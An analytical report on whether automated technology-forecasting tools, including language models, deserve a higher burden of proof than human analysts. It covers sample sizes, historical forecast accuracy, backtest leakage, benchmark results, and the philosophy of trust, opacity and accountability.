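Suppose an office wants to find out whether a tool that is right 70% of the time is really better than an expert who is right 60% of the time. Researchers commonly set a 5% significance level, so that two equally good sources will appear to differ only one time in 20. They also commonly ask for 80% power, so that a real difference of the expected size will show up four times in five. If the tool and the expert answer separate sets of questions, the number of resolved forecasts the office needs from each is about:

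7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. The first brackets give the chance variation in right-or-wrong results, and the formula divides by the square of the gap. An office that resolves 20 forecasts a year from each source would need nearly 18 years. If the tool were right 65% of the time rather than 70%, the office would need almost 1,500 forecasts from each source.

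The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's standard is low, at any certainty above 50%, but showing that a tool meets it still takes years. If the agency's respondents meant accuracy, a tool that is right 60% of the time would need about 194 resolved forecasts to show reliably that it beats a coin toss. Collecting that many would take almost ten years at 20 forecasts a year.

The office can often save time by asking both sources the same questions, so that neither looks better just because it got easier ones. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which source is more accurate, so the comparison depends on the questions where only one is right. Suppose only the tool is right on 15% of questions, only the expert on 5%, both on 55% and neither on 25%. The tool is still right 70% of the time and the expert 60%, but about 155 shared questions are now enough, which takes just under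 eight years.

The office saves time only if the two sources tend to get the same questions wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, the office would need about 360 shared questions and would save no time, although it would have only one set of questions to write and resolve. Asking for probabilities can also help, because a Brier score penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one.

These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. One lithium shortage could make twenty forecasts about battery prices fail together, and they would then provide little more evidence than a single forecast. The calculations also leave out the time it takes to get results. Many of the research funders whom Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed look at least five years ahead, so they would wait that long for their first result. By the time a tool had a convincing record, its developers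 would probably have replaced it.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argue that accuracy is desirable but not always necessary for a technology forecast to succeed, since nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate. An agency may benefit from preparing for something that never happens, but this doesn't help an official decide how far to believe a particular forecast, or whether to believe a tool over an expert who disagrees with it.

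### How old expert forecasts turned out

Researchers can get a long-range track record without waiting by scoring forecasts made decades ago. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined nine attributes and found that only two, the forecasting method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967.

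The table gives the main results. The figures for Fye and colleagues and for a small study of mental health care come from Kott and Perconti.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology forecasts scored by Fye and colleagues | 1–10 | The event happened close to the stated year | 38–39% |
| Technology forecasts scored by Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
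| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| 18 scenarios for mental health care | 30 | The forecaster correctly said whether it would happen | 72% |
| 81 military technologies | 20–30 | A working system existed by 2020 | 76% |

The studies mostly differ in what they counted as success, so their results don't show that people forecast better over 25 years than over five. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the time horizon, so a forecast made in 2010 for 2020 succeeded only if the event happened between 2017 and 2023. Kott and Perconti counted a military forecast as entirely true if by 2020 any technologically developed country had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally, so a technology could arrive 15 years early and still count.

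Kott and Perconti's scoring was lenient in other ways too. They gave partial credit and published their results two years before the deadline. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, and when they disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally took the prevailing view but gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best. But they also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that something might be possible if research went well became a statement that it would exist.

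Kott and Perconti's list of forecasts also contains contradictions. One forecaster expected an aircraft to carry an electromagnetic gun, and another expected no ground or air platform to have one. The 76% average therefore includes some forecasts that had to be wrong, and an official reading them in the 1990s would not have known which. The study also didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that missing a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one, and for a defence ministry worried about surprise it may be worse.

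A success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple guess would have done. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 18 mental health scenarios would do at least as well as the forecasters about one time in 20. Nobody can make the same calculation for the military forecasts, because there is no list of all the technologies that the forecasters could have named. Those forecasts were also scored without probabilities, so they have no Brier score and their calibration can't be measured.

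The reviews agree more closely about which subjects are easier to forecast. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, computing and communications had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. By their account, Albright found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in other fields. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. Albright attributed the success in computing to a trend that was already visible in 1967 and that forecasters could extend, as computers were becoming steadily cheaper and more capable. A good record in computing is therefore weak evidence that the same forecaster or program will do well on vaccines or aircraft engines.

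Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but that expert forecasts had the most predicted events that happened at all. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. This may partly reflect the questions each method was used to answer, because quantitative methods require data. If the conclusion holds up, an export-control office asking whether a technology will exist might reasonably prefer an expert, and a procurement office setting a delivery date might prefer a model.

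When experts do give ranges, they tend to make them too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier reviews of expert forecasts. Many of those forecasts were inaccurate and seriously overconfident, and the actual cost or performance fell outside the range too often.

### Experts against statistical models of cost

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is the best direct comparison of experts and models. It checks both kinds of forecast against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The expert forecasts came from earlier studies that had asked experts to estimate future costs, and the model forecasts were what simple statistical models would have predicted from various past years.

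The models used two regularities. Under Moore's law, as forecasters generalize it, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. For example, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that the cost of batteries has fallen by 28% with each doubling. At that rate, a battery would cost about 27% of its original price after four doublings (0.72⁴).

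The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central estimates were closer to it. But both underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. The experts' forecasts for 2030 generally had narrower ranges than the models', which is worrying given how often the experts' earlier ranges had missed the actual cost.

This is good evidence against assuming that experts are the safer choice, but it covers only six technologies, whose costs may have fallen for shared reasons such as government climate policies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* itself cautions that its results come from one period and a set of correlated technologies.

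Experts were also too cautious in forecasting battery prices. A collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks pointed to battery packs costing about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but prices reached that level in 2024.

Wright's law also has a weakness, because it needs a production forecast to forecast cost. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* combines the 28% fall in cost per doubling of production with production growth of 60% a year, and forecasts $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. At that growth rate, production would double four times in about six years, which is enough to bring the cost from $100 to $27. The 2050 figure makes sense only if growth slows sharply, so most of the uncertainty is about how much people will buy. Even a reliable learning rate isn't enough to determine the forecast. *The structure of technological learning* reports that, for equipment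 that makes hydrogen from water, several defensible versions of the model give very different projections from the same rate.

These models also need a history of production, which a new technology doesn't have. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a partial solution from 2024, in which researchers asked experts how complex a design was and how much customisation it needed, then used the answers to estimate how fast its cost would fall. For solar and wind power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. Still, the strongest evidence for statistical forecasting comes from technologies that companies already sell, and an agency funding basic research mostly wants to know about technologies that aren't on the market yet.

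### What FUSE and SciCast demonstrated

BAE Systems, a defence company, built ARBITER as part of the FUSE programme. Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues tested whether ARBITER could predict which technical terms would become much more common in patents within three years (*Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*). They gave it documents up to a certain year and compared its forecasts with later counts of the terms.

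ARBITER could draw on more than 200 indicators, such as the number of inventors using a term and how often patents described it as part of something else. It reduced an indicator's yearly figures to a single number, such as the slope of the trend. A Bayesian network, a statistical model that updates a probability as evidence comes in, then combined 30 to 50 of these numbers into a forecast.

In English patents, the system identified about half of the terms that became much more common (recall of 0.49), and about half of the terms it picked out did become much more common (precision of 0.52). The paper doesn't label the 0.52 as precision, but the context makes it clear. For Chinese patents, recall was 0.47 and precision was 0.61.

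How good these figures are depends on what percentage of terms became prominent. If 10% did, a precision of 0.52 would be about five times what choosing at random would achieve. If half did, it would be hardly better than chance. Babko-Malaya and colleagues don't give the percentage, although they think precision was higher in Chinese because more of the Chinese terms became prominent.

Much of ARBITER's predictive power came from the recent trend in a term's use. In English computing patents, that trend had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the term's later growth, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After the researchers controlled for earlier use, none of the other indicators had a correlation above 0.2. An analyst with a spreadsheet of yearly counts of each term's use might therefore have done nearly as well. The indicators were better at separating rising terms from the rest than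 at predicting how much a rising term would grow.

Babko-Malaya and colleagues predicted the frequency of single terms, which is easier than predicting the importance of a technology. To train their models on whole technologies, they would have needed correct past answers, which would have required people to agree on which technologies had mattered and when.

One of their examples shows the danger of confusing the two. Using data up to 2007, ARBITER gave "RFID antenna" the highest score of ten computing terms and "quantum computing" a score of zero, a forecast of no growth in patents by 2010. The researchers weren't surprised, because few patents had used the term. The forecast may have been correct, but a funder who took the zero as a judgment on the technology would have passed over a field in which governments have since invested heavily.

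SciCast's questions were about events rather than words, which brought them closer to what officials want to know. IARPA said independent testing showed that the market beat existing benchmarks by up to 40%. However, "up to" describes the best case, and the agency didn't name the benchmarks or give a Brier score. The programme also lasted only two years, so it could score only questions that resolved quickly. The Amazon question was not due to resolve until two and a half years after the programme ended.

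The market's accuracy may also have depended on its rewards. Most participants played for points. Laskey and colleagues found that small payments for activity caused use to spike, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. They then tested rewards for accuracy, offering the 15 best participants $2,250 each to spend at Amazon and the next 135 $225 each. A government market with weaker rewards might not have been as accurate.

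### Leakage in backtests

Developers can test a new tool immediately by running it on past data, as Babko-Malaya and colleagues did. This backtest is fair only if the tool has no access to information from after the forecast date. Otherwise, it may appear to predict an outcome that was already in its data, a problem called leakage.

Preventing leakage is fairly easy for a cost model, because researchers can delete every figure after a chosen year. Some hindsight can still remain if they chose that type of model because they knew it had worked for solar panels. A language model is much harder to test because its developers train it on enormous amounts of text. The date when that text ends is the model's cutoff. If the cutoff is August 2025, the model may have been trained on reports of a 2024 experiment that a researcher asks it to forecast.

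Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff removes the most obvious source of leaked answers, but others remain. A paper published after the cutoff may have appeared online months earlier as a preprint. A question may contain a name that scientists coined only after the discovery. If the model can search the web, it may find the answer there.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark called CUSP with these problems in mind. Its 17,429 questions are based on 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. For papers in the natural sciences, they searched several databases and used the earliest date on which each had appeared. They also removed new acronyms and the names of new methods from the questions.

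One of their experiments indicates how much leakage can matter. On a sample of 500 events, they let models search for information from before the cutoff and then gave them unrestricted access to the web. They scored predicted dates from 0 to 1, where 1 means the exact month. For events after GPT-5.4's cutoff, the pre-cutoff information improved its score by 0.07, and unrestricted access improved it by a further 0.44. A backtest that allowed unrestricted access would have counted the second improvement as forecasting skill, even though the model could have looked up the date.

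### Language models in 2026

Wu and colleagues tested six language models on four tasks. The models had to say whether a scientific advance would happen, choose the method behind it from four options, propose a method themselves and predict the date. The table gives three of the results for events after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Whether it would happen | Which method | Median error in date |
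| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4 months late |

Random guessing would score 50% in the first column and 25% in the second. (The paper's text gives the lowest score in the first column as 43.5%, but its table has 45.3%.) The models were good at recognising a promising method but no better than chance at predicting whether the advance would happen. They were also overconfident in those predictions, with an average gap of 16 to 31 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy.

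When the models had to propose a method themselves, their ideas were often plausible but seldom matched what scientists had done. GPT-5.4 scored highest for matching the real method, at 3.3 out of 10. This is a serious problem for anyone using a language model to plan research, because they could easily mistake a fluent, technically detailed proposal for a forecast.

However, the yes-or-no results may exaggerate the models' weakness. The models did little better on events from before their cutoffs, whose outcomes they might have read, so the difficulty of predicting the future can't be the only cause. Another possible cause is the way Wu and colleagues wrote the questions. They altered real findings, such as an opioid improving pain relief in mice, to create questions with the answer "no". That answer seems to mean only that the original paper didn't report the altered finding, and another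 laboratory could still have achieved it.

The finding that models predict dates too late also needs careful interpretation, because every date question concerned something that had already happened by March 2026. If a model predicted 2028 for a hundred advances and was right on average, only those that arrived early could have entered the benchmark, so the model would look too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also report that always guessing the average date of the events would have beaten every model, but no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

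Most comparisons between language models and human forecasters don't settle which is better at forecasting technology. As Wu and colleagues point out, general forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench ask about news, markets and geopolitics, so a model that matched people there might still be poor at predicting scientific results. In a more relevant comparison, they gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. The people were right on 73% of the yes-or-no questions, compared with 52.5% for the model, and chose the correct method 67% of the time, compared with 40%.

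The gap in the yes-or-no results can be detected with far fewer than 350 questions. By the same formula, about 84 answers from each would be enough. But leakage can affect people too. Many of the events had already happened when the participants answered, and although Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, some may have half-remembered a result. GPT-4o was also the weakest of the six at predicting dates and had one of the earliest cutoffs. So the comparison doesn't show that people would beat GPT-5.4, let alone newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Wu and colleagues did not test on these questions.

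Wu and colleagues have also written a set of questions about events that hadn't happened when the models answered, so the models couldn't have seen the outcomes. One question concerned OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when a system would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is only one question, and Wu and colleagues don't use the set to measure accuracy because the answers were not yet known when they ran the evaluation.

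## Whether the higher burden of proof is justified

Officials who have no track record for either their analysts or their software still have to decide which forecasts to act on. Many of the people Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed would want more proof from the software than from the analysts. The interviewees gave several reasons, and philosophers have given others, but only some of these support a higher standard of proof.

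Requiring a machine to be right more often than an analyst makes sense if the machine's mistakes do more damage, or if its past results are a worse guide to its future ones. Most other faults should already show up in the results. If software makes more wrong forecasts because it ignores politics, its accuracy will already be lower, and an official who also demands higher accuracy because it ignores politics is counting the same fault twice.

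### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose an analyst is right 60% of the time and each wrong forecast does the agency 10 units of harm. The analyst is wrong 40% of the time, so the average harm is 4 units per forecast. If a machine's errors are equally harmful, it matches the analyst when it is also right 60% of the time.

Now suppose a machine's error costs 2 more because nobody can answer for it. If p is the share of forecasts the machine gets right, it matches the analyst when:

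(1 − p) × 12 = 4

This gives a p of about 67%, so the extra cost justifies a premium of about 7 percentage points.

An official might prefer a rounder, safer threshold, such as 90%. A machine that is right 90% of the time is wrong once in ten forecasts, so its average loss equals the analyst's only if each error counts as a loss of 40. That total includes 10 for the wrong call and 30 more because a machine made it. Anyone who insists on 90% should be able to justify the extra 30.

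The higher burden of proof could be justified if a few of the machine's errors are much worse than the rest. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, has argued that one egregious mistake, such as identifying the wrong person as a criminal suspect, can be reason enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable, however rare such mistakes are. If nine in ten of the machine's errors each do 10 units of harm and the other one does 310, the average is 40 and the official is right to ask for 90%. But the official would need some reason to expect disasters from the machine in particular, since analysts can also overlook a new weapon.

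The required accuracy depends even more on how good the analyst is. With the same extra cost of 2, the machine must be right 58% of the time to match an analyst who is right half the time, and 79% of the time to match one who is right 75% of the time. That 21-point difference is about three times the 7-point premium. An office without accuracy scores for its experts can't do this calculation, even if everyone agrees on what a machine's errors cost.

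If the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's 50% threshold is a demand for accuracy, it would make sense for analysts who are right 60% of the time only if a machine's errors did at least 20% less harm than theirs. It would also make sense if the agency's respondents thought their existing process was no better than a coin toss, which is possible given how they described it.

This calculation ignores the price of the forecasts and treats a false alarm as no worse than a missed technology. An agency that worries mainly about being surprised by a new technology should compare the two sources on each kind of error separately.

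### Asking for reasons

An official can ask an analyst why she expects a technology to succeed. Philosophers usually treat learning from what someone says as different from reading an instrument. A colleague who makes a claim takes some responsibility for it, and scientists depend on this because none of them can check everything they use, as John Hardwig argued in papers from 1985 and 1991. A thermometer can't take responsibility for its readings, so its users rely on the people who built and tested it.

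Forecasting software doesn't fit well into the category of either colleague or instrument. Its output resembles a colleague's opinion, but no person holds that opinion. Its developers may also be unable to explain a particular forecast, whereas the makers of a thermometer can explain any reading. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that philosophers do not yet have an adequate account of how trust works when scientists depend on AI of this kind.

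Raising a machine's accuracy from 67% to 90% would not make it responsible for its forecasts. An official who wants someone to take responsibility for a forecast would do better to ask for a named person who chose the tool, tested it and can defend that choice.

The reasons analysts give may also be less informative than they seem. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan review evidence that much human decision-making is far from transparent. They suspect that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. For example, an analyst may say she expects a battery to succeed because three manufacturers have invested in it, when in fact a confident speaker at a conference persuaded her.

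Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of a machine's decisions should resemble the ones people give to justify their actions, which refer to beliefs and aims. In their view, officials should not usually insist on seeing an algorithm's inner workings, because nobody asks a human analyst to describe the activity of her neurons.

However, an analyst's reasons can be useful even if they aren't what led her to the forecast. If she cites investment by three manufacturers, her superior can check whether they invested and drop the forecast if they didn't. If questioning catches such mistakes, the fair comparison is between the machine's forecasts and the analyst's forecasts after questioning. The analyst's score will then include any benefit from the questions, so the machine should face the same test, with no higher burden of proof.

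### Opacity

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that is relevant to whether to believe its result. The process is essentially opaque if, given the person's nature, they could never know everything relevant.

Durán and Formanek (2018) explain in *Grounds for trust* that people may not know the steps of a computation, either because the computer discards them before anyone can see them or because there are too many to check. Someone who understands a computer's circuits can account for every step of a program that displays "hello world", but nobody has time to do this for a large simulation.

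Under Durán and Formanek's theory of computational reliabilism, researchers have good grounds to believe a simulation's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time. If people had to check every step first, they could never reasonably believe the results of a large simulation. The theory is adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. Unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, a good cup from a reliable one makes it more likely that the next cup will be good.

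In Goldman's theory, a person can have a justified belief without knowing that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter on this point. They expect researchers who trust a simulation because it passed a test to also have reasons for trusting the test, though they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

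- **Verification and validation.** Researchers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with the world.
- **Robustness.** Models with different structures give the same result. Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely about when it would peak, although one had it reaching 5–10% more people.
- **The history of the techniques.** Researchers know where the methods in the simulation have worked before and where they have failed.
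- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists approve the assumptions and judge whether the results fall in a plausible range.

Technology forecasters can verify their software immediately, but validation is slow because they have to wait for the outcomes. Robustness is quicker to test, but two programs that learned from the same papers may agree because both lack the same information. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, but they think fields where data are scarce, such as climate science, have to rely on it more. Data are also scarce for technologies that nobody has sold yet, so the case for trusting a tool that forecasts them would depend largely on experts, which is awkward if the tool's purpose is to correct those experts.

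Durán's *Beyond Transparency* has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, and it applies naturally to analysts too. By Humphreys' definition, an analyst's judgment is opaque to the official who receives it and probably to the analyst as well. If reliability gives people grounds for belief, opacity alone justifies no more than testing algorithms and analysts in the same way.

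Hill disagrees in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He accepts that AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that its opacity is more dangerous. Human thinking evolved slowly and works similarly in everyone, so people's hidden reasoning tends to go wrong in familiar ways. Developers build AI systems with different data and goals and change them quickly, so the systems may go wrong in new ways. Hill's most extreme example, taken from other writers, is the fear that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips, which no human would choose to do.

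A milder version of this argument applies to forecasting. Few analysts would suggest that quantum computing had no future because patents seldom mentioned it, but someone could easily read ARBITER's score of zero that way. If a tool's errors are unfamiliar, the people who use its forecasts will be worse at spotting them, and an error that nobody spots does more harm. This could justify holding automated forecasts to a higher burden of proof.

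The size of the extra burden of proof would depend on the tool. A model that extends a cost trend by a fixed percentage each year is more stable than any analyst, and an analyst can learn its weaknesses in an afternoon. A language model that its developer replaces every few months is much closer to what Hill has in mind. Hill also doesn't measure how uniform human reasoning is, and it was not especially uniform among the military forecasters of the 1990s, who contradicted each other about electromagnetic guns.

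### Who takes the blame

A wrong forecast may do more damage if nobody can be held accountable for it. The agency can't discipline the software, and may struggle to explain to Congress why it spent the money. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people who act on a computer's results must justify believing them, rather than assume they are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. This supports a higher burden of proof for automated forecasts, but only in proportion to the extra damage they could do.

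Experts are often less accountable than this comparison assumes. A specialist who makes a forecast in 2026 about 2045 may have retired before anyone can check it. If the office doesn't score forecasts, even a specialist who stays may never learn that a forecast was wrong. The extra 2 in the example is therefore appropriate only for an office that holds its experts to account.

Requiring a human to approve every forecast provides someone to hold responsible, but that person may have little control over the forecasting system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. They take the blame when the automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation.

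One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

The operators had made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident. A presidential commission recognised many of these problems but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

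An analyst who has to approve machine forecasts could end up in a similar position. Suppose a tool ranks a field highly based on millions of documents, the analyst passes the ranking on, and the field comes to nothing. The report has the analyst's name on it, but it may not name the people who chose the tool, decided what data it would use and gave the analyst an hour to review its output.

This also helps explain why an analyst might demand 90% accuracy. If superiors blame people more for trusting a machine than for trusting an expert, the extra 30 may be mostly the expected damage to the analyst's career. That damage is real for the analyst, but the agency created the problem and could remove it. Until it does, it will get worse forecasts. If it rejects a machine that is right 80% of the time because the threshold is 90%, it loses 4 per forecast instead of 2.4, a figure that already includes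 the extra 2 for each machine error.

Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often people take the blame for machines. The operators in those accidents also had minutes to react, while an analyst may have days and can refuse to pass a forecast on. The risk of taking the blame for a machine is greatest when the analyst has a duty to approve forecasts but no time or information to judge them.

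### Missing context

The CIA official whom Sylak-Glassman and colleagues interviewed considered analysts essential because they answer the question "so what?", which a forecast of phrase counts doesn't answer. Analysts may also have information that the software lacks. FUSE used only published literature, so it couldn't have accounted for a secret test that an analyst had read about.

If missing information makes the machine less accurate, giving the machine and the analyst the same test will show this, as long as the test includes cases in which the analyst had information the machine lacked. Leaving those cases out would overstate the machine's accuracy.

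Requiring a machine's forecasts to be more accurate won't make them more useful if they don't cover what the agency needs to know. An official should first decide what that is, then get forecasts of it from both the machine and the analyst. Many of the tools in the IDA study could not have been compared directly with analysts this way, because they didn't forecast what a technology would do.

### One model in many agencies

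If many agencies buy the same tool, they will all get the same wrong answer when it fails. How much this matters depends on whether the agencies serve as backups for one another.

If ten agencies each have a 60% chance of noticing an important new technology, and their analysts work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰). If all ten replace their analysts with the same tool, which also has a 60% chance of noticing it, the chance that all ten miss it is 40%. On average, four agencies miss the technology in both cases. But if the government needs only one agency to notice, the single tool is far worse, and it would need about a 99.99% chance of noticing the technology to match the analysts.

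However, analysts aren't independent. They read the same journals, attend the same conferences and consult the same specialists. The overcautious expert forecasts of battery prices, for instance, are hard to explain as unrelated mistakes. Suppose that for a quarter of new technologies, all ten analysts adopt the prevailing view, and that this view is wrong 40% of the time. The chance that all ten miss a technology is then about 10%, and a single tool would match them if it were right 90% of the time.

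Demanding 90% accuracy would be reasonable only for a tool that replaces analysts across the government, because each error can do more harm when every agency shares it. Suppose instead that the agencies kept their analysts, who had a 10% chance of all missing a technology. Adding a tool that was right only 60% of the time would cut the chance that everyone missed it to 4%, as long as the tool's mistakes were unrelated to the analysts'. The agencies could also buy different tools from one another, which may be easier than finding one that is right 90% of the time.

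Sharing a tool has advantages too. Its developer can correct a fault for every agency at once, whereas nobody can correct a mistaken belief in ten analysts at once. The agencies can also combine their results, so ten offices asking different questions could collect as many forecasts in one year as a single office would in ten, though they would still have to wait for the outcomes.

### When conditions change

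In a study cited by Sylak-Glassman and colleagues, the National Research Council warns that extending a trend can work well while the forces behind it stay the same but can fail if they change. If a government banned exports of a metal that every battery manufacturer needs, an analyst who reads the news would probably reconsider a forecast of falling battery prices. A program that uses only past prices would produce the same forecast as the day before, with no sign that anything was wrong.

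A record from stable years can make an automated forecasting tool look better than it is, which is a good reason to hold it to a higher burden of proof. Suppose a tool is right 75% of the time in stable years but only 30% of the time after a major change, while an analyst is right 60% and 50% of the time. If one year in five follows a major change, the tool's overall accuracy is 66% and the analyst's is 58%. An official who had seen only the stable years would overestimate the tool's accuracy by nine percentage points and the analyst's by two.

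In this example the tool is still the better choice. But to match the analyst overall, it would have to be right 65% of the time in stable years, compared with the analyst's 60%. The extra five points make up for what the official hasn't been able to test. If the official later sees how both sources perform after a major change, those results can replace the five-point margin.

Analysts can also be slow to notice change, as the experts on energy costs were. An official should therefore not assume that a human analyst will recognise a turning point, and should look for forecasts the analyst made before past turning points.

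### No track record

Neither a new tool nor a newly hired analyst has a record of real forecasts. The analyst has a degree and references, and the tool may have results from tests on past data, although leakage can inflate them. If an office lets new analysts advise on funding before anyone has scored their forecasts, it needs a reason to require scored forecasts from a new tool.

One possible reason for the higher burden of proof is that officials know more about analysts in general than about a new kind of software, so they might need more evidence to become equally confident in the software. Suppose every source is either good, and right 70% of the time, or useless, and right half the time. An official is initially 80% sure that a respected expert is good but only 50% sure about a new tool, and will rely on either one once they are 95% sure it is good. If 70% of the forecasts from each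 come true, the official will need about 19 forecasts from the expert and about 36 from the tool.

In this example, the official applies the same standard to the expert and the tool, and the tool needs more forecasts only because the official trusted it less at the start. That is fair if the expert deserved the extra trust. However, past expert forecasts have a mixed record, so the official needs some evidence to justify 80% confidence in an expert whose forecasts have not been scored.

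When a developer updates a tool, the old version's record may be a poor guide to how well the new one forecasts. An office could rerun the old questions on each new version and ask for more evidence if many of the answers changed. It could also decide in advance how many scored forecasts a tool needs before the office stops requiring more evidence from it than from its analysts. Without such a limit, staff who disliked a tool could keep treating it as new indefinitely.

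## How managers come to trust a forecasting tool

An office can decide how much evidence it wants from a forecasting tool, get that evidence, and still not use the tool. In the 2010s, for example, US intelligence agencies paid for two systems whose forecasts were often more accurate than those in the agencies' own reports, but their analysts hardly ever cited either. At the National Hurricane Center, by contrast, forecasters began using AI models during the 2025 season. Both organisations had evidence of accuracy, so the difference must be partly due to what their managers wanted and what their staff stood to gain or lose.

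### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent's trustworthiness is what it can actually do, and reliance is how people use it.

People's beliefs about a tool shape their attitude to it, and that attitude shapes what they intend to do, but circumstances may stop them from acting on that intention. An analyst can trust a forecasting tool but not use it because a briefing is due in an hour and the software takes a day to learn. Another analyst may distrust the same tool but use it because a superior insists. Surveys of officials' trust in a tool and counts of how often they use it are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

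Trusting automation too much or too little can do harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Well-calibrated trust makes both mistakes less likely, and the West Point cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's.

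Trust should also vary with quality. If a manager trusts a tool that is right 55% of the time almost as much as one that is right 85% of the time, that trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution. They use "specificity" for how closely trust is tied to a particular function. Trust has low specificity if a manager sees a program predict which phrases will spread through patents and then trusts it to predict which technologies will matter, which is a different function.

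Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the tool has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that depends on only one of these tends to be fragile. People can also trust an agent they have no direct experience of. For example, they trust an engineer they have never met because they know that engineers have to go through training and regulation.

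A manager considering a long-range forecasting tool usually has little evidence of its past performance, so they have to judge it by its method, its designers' intentions and other people's opinions. Forecasting software also has no equivalent of an engineer's licence, so colleagues' opinions are likely to matter a lot.

### Why analysts look to their managers

The Air Force respondents in the IDA study said that a tool needs managers' trust. That trust matters because managers decide whether to buy the tool and renew the contract, and they choose what analysts get promoted for. They also present the forecast to their own superiors, who may ask them to defend it.

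An analyst who may take the blame for a failed forecast has little reason to cite a tool unless her manager has shown some interest in it, even if she thinks it is better than the specialists she normally consults. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in their organisation depended on whether they thought it supported them and treated them fairly. An analyst who expects fair treatment after a failed forecast has less to lose by citing a tool.

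A developer who wants managers to trust a forecasting tool could show them its track record or find someone they respect to recommend it. Experiments suggest that, for professionals, the recommendation may matter about as much as the track record.

### Track record against status

*Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) distinguished experienced credibility, which comes from seeing how an adviser's past forecasts turned out, from presumed credibility, which comes from the adviser's status.

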